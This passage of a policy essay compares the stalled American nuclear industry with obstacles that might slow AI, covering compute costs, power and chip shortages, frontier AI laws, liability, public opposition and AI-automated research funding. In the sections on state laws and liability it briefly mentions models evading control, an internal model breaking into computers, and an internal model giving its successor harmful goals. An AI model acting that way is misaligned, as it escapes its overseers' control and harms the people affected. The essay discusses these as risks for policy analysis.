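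Private companies may well have needed the cap to start building reactors, but it did not keep them building once costs rose and demand weakened.

### Accidents that did not happen

If the 124 cancelled American reactors had each run for 40 years, they would have added 4,960 reactor-years of operation. The world has had three severe accidents at power stations (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 20,000 reactor-years. At the same rate, the expected number of severe accidents at the cancelled reactors would have been roughly 0.7.

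Three accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and the harm they did varied enormously. Three Mile Island released little radiation. The World Health Organization estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, and other estimates are several times higher. At Fukushima, as AI Impacts notes, the Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation, while forecasts of eventual cancers range from none to a few hundred. American plants have containment buildings, which Chernobyl lacked, so an accident at one would more likely resemble Three Mile Island or Fukushima.

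The stall also kept old reactors in service. According to EIA's *U.S. nuclear industry*, the average American reactor is about 44 years old. Newer designs such as Westinghouse's AP1000 can cool themselves by natural air circulation in an emergency, with less need for operator action. Operators have upgraded their old plants, but a country that stops building cannot replace them with safer ones. The stall therefore reduced the number of reactors that could fail, but it did not necessarily make each remaining one safer.

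### Warheads and reactors

Nuclear arsenals followed a different course from civil reactors. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, when utilities were still ordering many reactors. The Soviet stockpile more than tripled between 1970 and 1986, while American reactor orders fell from dozens a year to none. The world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and is now about 12,000.

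The military did not need the civil industry to succeed. Governments had their own plants for making plutonium and enriched uranium, and they paid for warheads because of the Cold War, regardless of the price of electricity. Arsenals shrank when the Cold War ended and the two sides agreed to reduce them. Civil reactors helped with the reductions. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as reactor fuel, which supplied about a tenth of US electricity during those years. If Americans had abandoned their existing reactors as well as their plans for new ones, that market would not have existed.

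Civil nuclear power could still have increased the danger by helping more countries build a bomb. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements to provide help with peaceful nuclear technology. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced a military threat. The help gives them trained scientists, materials and equipment, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable. India, the classic case, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

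Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, disagreed in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepted that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but found that countries with such programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He gave two political reasons. An energy programme attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence services, so a secret weapons effort is easier to discover. It also makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions, because its reactors and fuel often come from foreign suppliers.

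Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because Fuhrmann included agreements on training and research reactors, whereas Miller looked at programmes to generate electricity. Their findings could both be true if small research programmes are useful cover for a weapons programme and large power stations are not. The stall affected power stations, so Miller's evidence is more relevant here, and it suggests that the stall did little to stop weapons spreading. A country determined to build a bomb also doesn't need a nuclear power industry. North Korea has tested several bombs and has never had a commercial power reactor.

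### Deaths from the fuel burned instead

When a country closes reactors or doesn't build them, it usually burns more coal or gas, and the fine particles in the smoke cause heart and lung disease. Researchers have studied this most closely in Germany, because its phase-out had a clear starting date.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity. It put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. That estimate is based on 1,100 additional deaths a year (Washington Examiner, *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*). At that rate, the phase-out would kill more people in four years than the World Health Organization estimated Chernobyl would kill among those most exposed to it.

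In the published version of the study, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated a lower total cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, so the earlier figure of 1,100 deaths may also be too high. Most of the cost still came from air pollution, and they concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

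Japan shut down all of its reactors after Fukushima and later restarted some. Kharecha and Sato (2019) calculated that Japan and Germany together could have prevented about 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 if they had cut back fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. Electricity also became more expensive in Japan. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that households responded by using less heating in cold weather, and estimated that this caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities from 2011 to 2014.

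AI Impacts similarly estimated that moving a fifth of US electricity generation from coal to nuclear power would prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year, or about 2,000 if the reactors replaced gas. Accidents and other harms from the extra reactors would cause around 20 deaths a year. The coal figure is probably too high for modern American plants, because the death rate comes from older European plants with worse filters, but it would have to be a thousand times too high for the reactors to cause more deaths than they prevented.

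These estimates assume that fossil fuels replace the lost nuclear power. A country that replaces its reactors with wind and solar power avoids most of the deaths, though it could have avoided more deaths by closing coal plants first.

### How long such stalls last

Reactor construction in the United States stalled for decades without a ban. Between 1978 and 2013, no company there started building a reactor that it later finished, and by the time construction resumed, the industry had lost much of its skill. At the two sites where companies were building AP1000 reactors, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The owners of one site, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The second new reactor at the other site, Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2024.

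Heninger has looked for other cases in which people left a valuable technology unused, and his colleague Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from them in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. One case is geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but scientists and activists have opposed even small experiments. Another is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

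In both cases, social norms caused much of the stall. A drug company that infected volunteers without approval would have faced legal penalties and lost its standing with doctors. Regulators also had little reason to hurry, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely notice when they delay something useful. But norms can change quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold.

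Korzekwa also points out that it is often unclear who would have made money from the unused technology, which is a good reason to doubt these examples. Cleaner air benefits millions of people a little, but a utility cannot charge them for it. Since nobody could have captured most of the value, these cases are weaker evidence about whether a company would resist a technology that could make it rich.

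Nuclear power is reviving, at least politically. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050. France has abandoned its target of cutting nuclear power's share of its electricity to half. Companies are preparing to restart closed reactors in Michigan and Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania reactor is at Three Mile Island, next to the one that melted down, and Microsoft has agreed to buy its electricity for data centres.

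Construction has been slower to revive. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) reports that reactors generated a record amount of electricity in 2025, but that this was only 9% of the world's supply, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s. Companies began building eleven reactors that year, nine of them in China and none in the United States or western Europe. The Australian news site RenewEconomy cites a count of 404 reactors in operation at the start of 2026, down from 438 in 2002. In its baseline projection, EIA expects US nuclear capacity to stay about the same until 2050 and nuclear power's share of US electricity to fall to 12–15%.

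A stall like this can be reversed, but a change of government policy doesn't reverse it quickly, because builders have to recover skills they lost while nothing was being built.

### Where the comparison with AI works

The most worrying similarity is that governments can fund a dangerous use after the civilian market has failed. An army or intelligence agency can buy AI for cyberattacks even if hospitals don't buy it. AI companies can also use an unreleased model themselves to write code and do research, whereas a reactor is worthless to a utility that lacks permission to operate it.

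Public fear could also work in a similar way. People who oppose nuclear power still cite accidents from decades ago, and the public has often objected to more than the particular fault. Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors better, but many people took it as a reason to have no reactors at all. A frightening accident with one AI system might lead voters to reject medical or educational tools that had nothing to do with it.

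Compliance costs can also rise without anyone intending to stop a technology. American regulators never decided to end reactor construction, but their rules, each with its own justification, together helped make it uneconomic. Rules for AI could accumulate in the same way, particularly for a hospital that has to repeat its safety checks whenever the model changes. However, training a model takes months, rather than the decade it can take to build a reactor, so the rules are less likely to change before a developer finishes.

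### Where it fails

Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this physical bottleneck made it possible to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and that AI has no equivalent. The core AI techniques are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect rival countries to match the best models within months.

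Advanced chips are a partial exception, because companies need huge numbers of them to train a frontier model. Korzekwa points out that more of the nuclear experience will apply if dangerous AI requires large facilities and equipment that officials can track. But chips only limit who can train or run a model on a large scale. Unlike someone who steals the plans for a reactor and still has to build it, anyone who gets a copy of a trained model avoids the cost of training it.

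Inspectors would also have a harder job with AI than with nuclear power. A nuclear power station takes years to build and is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine.

Copying changes the size of the risk, too. The danger from reactors grows roughly in line with the number in operation, so a country that builds half as many avoids about half of the accidents. A single AI system might be able to cause a global catastrophe, in which case keeping it away from most customers would not reduce the danger in proportion. Every copy of an AI model could also have the same fault from the start. France had a mild version of this problem in 2022, after inspectors found corrosion in the pipes of one reactor and then in others of related designs. EDF had to shut many reactors for checks and repairs, and the fleet's output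 that year was almost 30% below its ten-year average.

Stalled nuclear power also left no overhang of unused capacity. The United States didn't have a large stock of finished reactors waiting for permission to start, and its ability to build new ones declined with disuse. By contrast, an AI company that withholds a model still has it and could start selling it within a day of deciding to.

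## What could stall AI, and which stages would each obstacle stop?

High costs, safety rules and weak demand stalled American nuclear power without anyone banning it. AI also faces high costs and new rules, along with lawsuits and public opposition. As of late 2026, these obstacles can delay a data centre for years or keep chatbots from being used in therapy, but they do little to stop a company from using a model it has already trained.

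### The price of running a model

Developers pay once to train a model and again each time someone uses it. The cost of each use depends on how many tokens (word fragments) the model reads and writes.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. Competition is probably part of the reason, since the number of companies developing such models rose from 9 to 47 over the same period. The model with the best performance for its price usually keeps that position for only a few months.

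A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than chatbots do. After an 80% price cut, a task costs more than before if it takes over five times as many tokens. Suppose a chatbot's answer cost one cent in January 2024. After that price cut, an agent that uses 100 times as many tokens costs 20 cents, which is a bargain if it replaces an hour of a lawyer's time, but not if it replaces a web search.

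The strongest models also cost more per token. In April 2026 Anthropic priced Mythos for its Glasswing partners at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time. At those rates, a job that reads four million tokens and writes 400,000 costs $150, compared with $30 on Opus. Few companies would pay $150 to have their email sorted, though many would pay it for a day of skilled programming.

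High prices therefore limit what people use a model for, but they would have to be extreme to give a developer a reason not to sell it at all. They affect internal deployment least, because a developer using its own model pays for chips and electricity but not for a profit margin.

### Electricity, chips and memory

Even a customer willing to pay for a model needs a data centre with the capacity to run it. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The report projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's November outlook raised the projection slightly, to roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

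Builders are already planning for this growth. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites have a combined projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Running them all at full power for a year would use about 438 TWh, almost as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

The equipment takes years to arrive. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's findings, gives waiting times of two to three years for transformers, five years for gas turbines and one to two years for high-end memory. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Projects also have to wait for grid connections. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide, a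 figure that includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres.

Some developers try to avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, usually from gas. A data centre needs power even when a generator fails, so they have to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, the IEA calculates. They also have to wait for turbines. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts of on-site power that developers have proposed are under construction.

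These shortages slow growth without stopping it. The agency expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25% a year, down from 50% in 2025. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but much of that saving is offset by more demanding uses such as video generation and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

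A developer short of chips has to divide them between training the next model, its own research and its customers. Serving hundreds of millions of people takes many more chips than serving a few thousand employees, so a shortage is most likely to delay public release or force the developer to ration access. It can also postpone a large training run. It is least likely to prevent internal deployment, which may also be the most valuable use of the chips.

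### What the AI laws require

The EU's AI Act and three American state laws set rules for frontier models, but none requires developers to get permission before training or releasing these models.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The state laws start at 10<sup>26</sup>, ten times higher, and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same core template.

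| Law | Start date | Duties for released models | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | Largely exempt if the use is purely internal |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a transparency report, including a summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Published safety framework must cover internal use; confidential risk summaries go to the state |
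| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Filing from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus independent audits |

All three states define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The risk can come from a model's development, storage or use as well as its deployment, so the definition covers unreleased models.

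The main public duty applies only at release, though. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model, and defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written before the three states passed these laws, reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than public release. In these three states, however, a developer that keeps a model to itself has not deployed it and owes the public no transparency report.

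California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Officials keep these summaries confidential. Late amendments to the bill removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

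Developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage risk, including how they review the evidence before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". This gives the state some control over internal deployment, but each company writes its own rules.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest. From 2028, it requires an independent auditor to check each year that a large developer is complying, including with its duties on internal use. From January 2027, a large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. New York requires a similar filing. As written, the Illinois filing rule could stop even training, but the statement should be easy to file because it mostly consists of names, addresses and major owners. The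 penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

The state laws are also unlikely to delay release much. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the rules that could, but a developer can meet the reporting duty with the system card that leading companies already publish at launch, which describes the model and its safety tests. The laws do speed up disclosure when something goes wrong. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois law allow 72 hours.

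The EU can impose far larger penalties. The maximum fine for a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer might respond by releasing the model elsewhere first.

EU law is much weaker on internal use. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training. But most other duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and the act's preamble excludes a company's own model when it is used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. Writing the code for a commercial chatbot might well count as essential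 to a product, while purely exploratory research might not.

The AI Act also regulates particular uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Companies in these areas need risk management, records and human oversight, all of which slow adoption. Many of these rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027.

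The clearest legal delays of 2026 came from the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, not from these four laws. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the export controls on Fable may have delayed internal deployment as well, though not development. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign employee as an export, so a restriction on sales could also affect a company's own staff. Both companies now sell more capable successors, so the delays were temporary, but they show that a government can stop a release quickly without a new AI law.

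### Who pays when AI does harm

Liability discourages companies from causing damage by making them pay for it. It is about to become stricter in the EU, where the revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

Under the directive, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The harm can include medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim, so the directive does not help a bank whose AI agent makes an expensive mistake. In 2025, the Commission dropped a separate proposal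 for AI liability.

In the United States, judges are applying older law to AI. A 14-year-old in Florida killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and his mother sued its maker, Character Technologies. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed her to pursue product liability claims, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. Between those dates, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots but kept the service open to adults. The lawsuit was probably one reason for the restriction, along with pressure from regulators and parents.

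Companies that adopt AI can be liable too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A hospital whose chatbot gave a patient wrong information could owe millions.

Most businesses would want insurance against such claims, but some insurers are becoming less willing to provide it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds one to a company's general liability policy no longer pays for injuries or damage arising from generative AI. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion covering almost any use of AI in several types of business policy. Because other insurers, including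 Munich Re, sell separate AI cover, the exclusions make adoption more expensive, particularly for small companies, but not impossible.

*Beware delaying public deployment* raises the concern that liability would delay the release of AI but not its internal use. The largest American AI settlement so far is a partial counterexample. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated copies of about 500,000 books. The claim was about how the company obtained the books, so it did not depend on Anthropic having sold a model trained on them. Liability can therefore make training more expensive. A company could also be liable if an internal model broke into someone else's computers, and the EU directive can apply to a product that a business uses commercially in the EU but never sells.

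But people can only sue over harm they know about. A customer who gets dangerous advice from a released model can save the conversation, but outsiders can't see what an unreleased model does. Lawsuits are also poorly suited to the feared route to losing control, in which an internal model gives its successor harmful goals. Nobody is injured until the successor acts, and by then a court may be unable to help. For both released and unreleased models, damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of paying them would add little to the threat of bankruptcy.

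The concern is therefore mostly right about the kind of internal use that matters for catastrophic risk, but less convincing as a prediction of long delays. Developers have kept releasing models despite pending lawsuits, and so far liability has changed who may use their products more than whether they release them. Lawmakers could make the incentives more equal by requiring developers to insure internal use, as the United States required nuclear operators to carry insurance, though insurers would struggle to price the coverage.

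### Opposition to data centres and job losses

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71% feared that AI would put too many people permanently out of work. Many people with these worries use AI anyway, so polls are a poor guide to adoption. Opposition is more effective when it can work through an institution, such as a planning board or a union.

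Data centres give opponents a local target. Residents object to noise, water use and the prospect of higher electricity bills. The IEA finds that data centres can lower electricity prices where a grid has spare supply, but can raise them where new demand requires new power stations and lines.

Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition to data centers in the United States, counted about $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. They blocked about a quarter of that outright. The IEA puts capital spending by the largest technology companies at over $400 billion for all of 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable because a project's cost is spread over several years, but local opposition is clearly a substantial obstacle.

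Some governments have paused new data centres or tried to. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, began a one-year ban on applications to build them. Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide moratorium on large data centres in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and began allowing them again in 2022, with stricter efficiency standards. A local ban usually sends a developer somewhere else, so opponents would need to win in many places at once to limit the world's supply of computing power. Bans that widespread would slow both training and public use, but a company could still keep its best model running for its own staff, as it could during a chip shortage.

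Workers who fear for their jobs have more influence over adoption. About 11,500 US film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Their new contract lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days, and later won limits on port automation. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though therapists may still use it for administrative work. The state said it wanted to protect patients, but the law also protects therapists' jobs.

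These victories cover particular tasks in organised or licensed occupations. Unorganised workers such as freelance translators have no contract through which to refuse AI, and their customers can stop hiring them. Job losses could still lead to broader restrictions if they became large enough to decide elections.

### Sector delays or a general stall?

The delays from these obstacles add up if they follow one another, but not if they run at the same time. A data centre that has to wait three years for a transformer and two for memory can order both at the start and wait three years in total. But if a developer spends four months testing a model before release, a hospital then takes a year to buy it, and the hospital's insurer takes another six months to agree to cover it, patients wait 22 months. The developer's own engineers have been using the model from the beginning.

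Some sectors would be slow to adopt AI even without new laws or protests. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using AI. The OECD warns that cybersecurity worries could increasingly slow adoption as companies connect agents to their systems. These worries could affect many sectors at once, and more capable agents might make them worse, because a mistake by an agent with access to a company's payments is more serious than a mistake in a chat window.

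In late 2026 these obstacles are delaying AI in particular sectors. Software companies face few of them, whereas hospitals face nearly all. A general stall would probably need a shock that strengthened several obstacles at once, such as a loss of investor confidence. The IEA expects the largest technology companies to increase their capital spending by another 75% in 2026, to around $700 billion, and says companies can no longer fund data centres without outside money. With less of it, developers would have less to spend on training and fewer chips for customers. A major accident could have the same effect and also lead insurers to withdraw and legislators to pass stricter laws.

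Even then, a developer with a trained model and enough chips to run it could keep using it unless a government specifically ordered it to stop. The table shows the effect of each obstacle at its late-2026 strength.

| Obstacle | Training | Internal deployment | Release | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running strong models | No direct effect | Little effect | Can limit access to the largest models | Rules out low-value uses |
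| Shortages of power, chips and memory | Slow the largest runs | Little effect | Can delay release or force rationing | Slow heavy use |
| EU AI Act | Notification only | Largely exempt | Can delay or block it in the EU | Will slow regulated uses |
| State AI laws | Filing only | Confidential reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Little delay | Almost no effect |
| US restrictions on individual models | None so far | Possible delay | Have delayed it by months | Wait for release |
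| Liability and insurance | Raise the cost of data | Little effect | Restrict some users and features | Slow it where mistakes are expensive |
| Opposition to data centres | Slows new capacity | Little effect | May limit capacity for users | Little direct effect |
| Resistance to job losses | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Blocks some uses in organised or licensed work |

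## Can AI capability keep advancing if its products do not spread?

The obstacles of late 2026 do little to stop a developer from using a model it has already trained. Building a better one takes billions more dollars, most of which come from customers or from investors who expect customers. If AI products stopped spreading, the leading companies could probably keep improving their models for a year or two on the cash they have. After that, they would need AI to do much more of the research, or funding from another source.

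### How sales pay for better models

A developer sells access to its models and spends the proceeds on computing power. Some of it serves customers, and the rest goes to experiments and training a better model, which attracts more customers. Investors speed this up by paying for chips before the revenue arrives. Todd calls this cycle a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

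In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for future models, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a lower figure for compute, but by either figure the company spent far more on future models than on serving customers.

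This makes research vulnerable to a fall in sales. If Anthropic's revenue had been half as large, it would have taken in about $8.1 billion less in those six months and saved only about $1.2 billion on serving customers. The difference, $6.9 billion, is about 70% of what it spent on research compute.

Anthropic is still growing, but more slowly. Its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing, at least for now. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue extended over a full year, was reportedly roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI also reportedly made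 an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its last quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest revenue | $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About $50 billion a year, as of November |
| Latest quarterly operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Funds available | $146.6 billion in September, including a credit line, plus $81 billion from its November share sale | $130 billion on its balance sheet |
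| Valuation | About $2.2 trillion in early December | Privately held; has lowered the valuation it is seeking |

### What a shortfall would do

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year. At that rate, $130 billion would last almost three years. If its revenue halved and its costs stayed the same, the money would last less than two years. Investors are already more cautious. The company is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target.

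Anthropic loses less money but has promised to spend more. It has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months of September, and nearly half of the total by the end of 2030. If sales stayed at last quarter's level, they would bring in about $68 billion over a year, which would not quite cover the first year's commitments, let alone salaries. The company has enough cash to fill that gap for a while, and it has termination rights or unmet conditions on about $214 billion of the commitments. But most of its customers can cut their usage with little or no notice.

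Research might speed up at first. Anthropic owes much of its compute bill regardless of how much its customers use, so if they left, it could give their share of the chips to its researchers. It would have trouble later, when it had to pay for renewed contracts or newer chips without their revenue.

Companies with other profitable businesses, such as Google's parent, Alphabet, could keep paying for AI research long after a company that sells only AI had run out of money. Alphabet made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. But its shareholders might object to heavy spending on a product that few people wanted.

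All this assumes that sales fall. A developer that withholds its strongest model can still sell weaker ones, so withholding doesn't necessarily cost it much revenue. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and ten gave scarce compute as a reason for companies to keep their strongest models internal. One estimated that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. The same number mentioned financial pressure to release, and a startup founder said that "holding a model back is expensive" for companies that have to keep raising money. Companies short of compute therefore have a reason to keep their strongest models internal until they need the revenue from releasing them.

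### AI that does AI research

A developer with less money could still make progress if AI did more of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cites Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also estimates, using its own models to rate the work, that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI and Google report that their staff use AI in almost all technical work, but give less precise figures.

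None of this directly measures progress. AI can write a lot of code that makes no difference to the next model. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on tasks with well-specified goals, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up on its main benchmark measure fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

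METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, there will be AI that a company would rather rely on than the best human researchers.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the results may not carry over to more complex work. Still, METR had no financial stake in finding a speed-up, and Anthropic has since reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration,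 which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, mainly because of what it expected from future models.

For a stall, the most important dispute is about how much of the speed-up depended on extra compute. Lorica reports METR's confidence that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain it. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more of that too. He uses a simple formula:

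*pace of progress = (research labour)*<sup>0.55</sup> *× (research compute)*<sup>0.45</sup>

Labour here includes work by people and by AI. Doubling it while compute stays the same makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. Once Tadepalli counts the growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

If he is right, a company that lost its revenue would also lose a large part of its recent speed-up. AI would still help, but METR's doubling would overstate how much of the faster pace could continue if spending fell.

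### When progress speeds itself up

AI could make up for lost revenue more completely if each improvement made AI better at AI research, so that the next improvement came sooner. But ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Chan and colleagues compare these two effects using a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort.

Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when research labour doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the quality of the software also doubles the research labour. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of labour produces more than one doubling of software quality, which more than doubles the labour again, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if *r* is below 1, it gradually slows.

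In the underlying model, *A* is software quality and *E* is research labour:

*dA/dt* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

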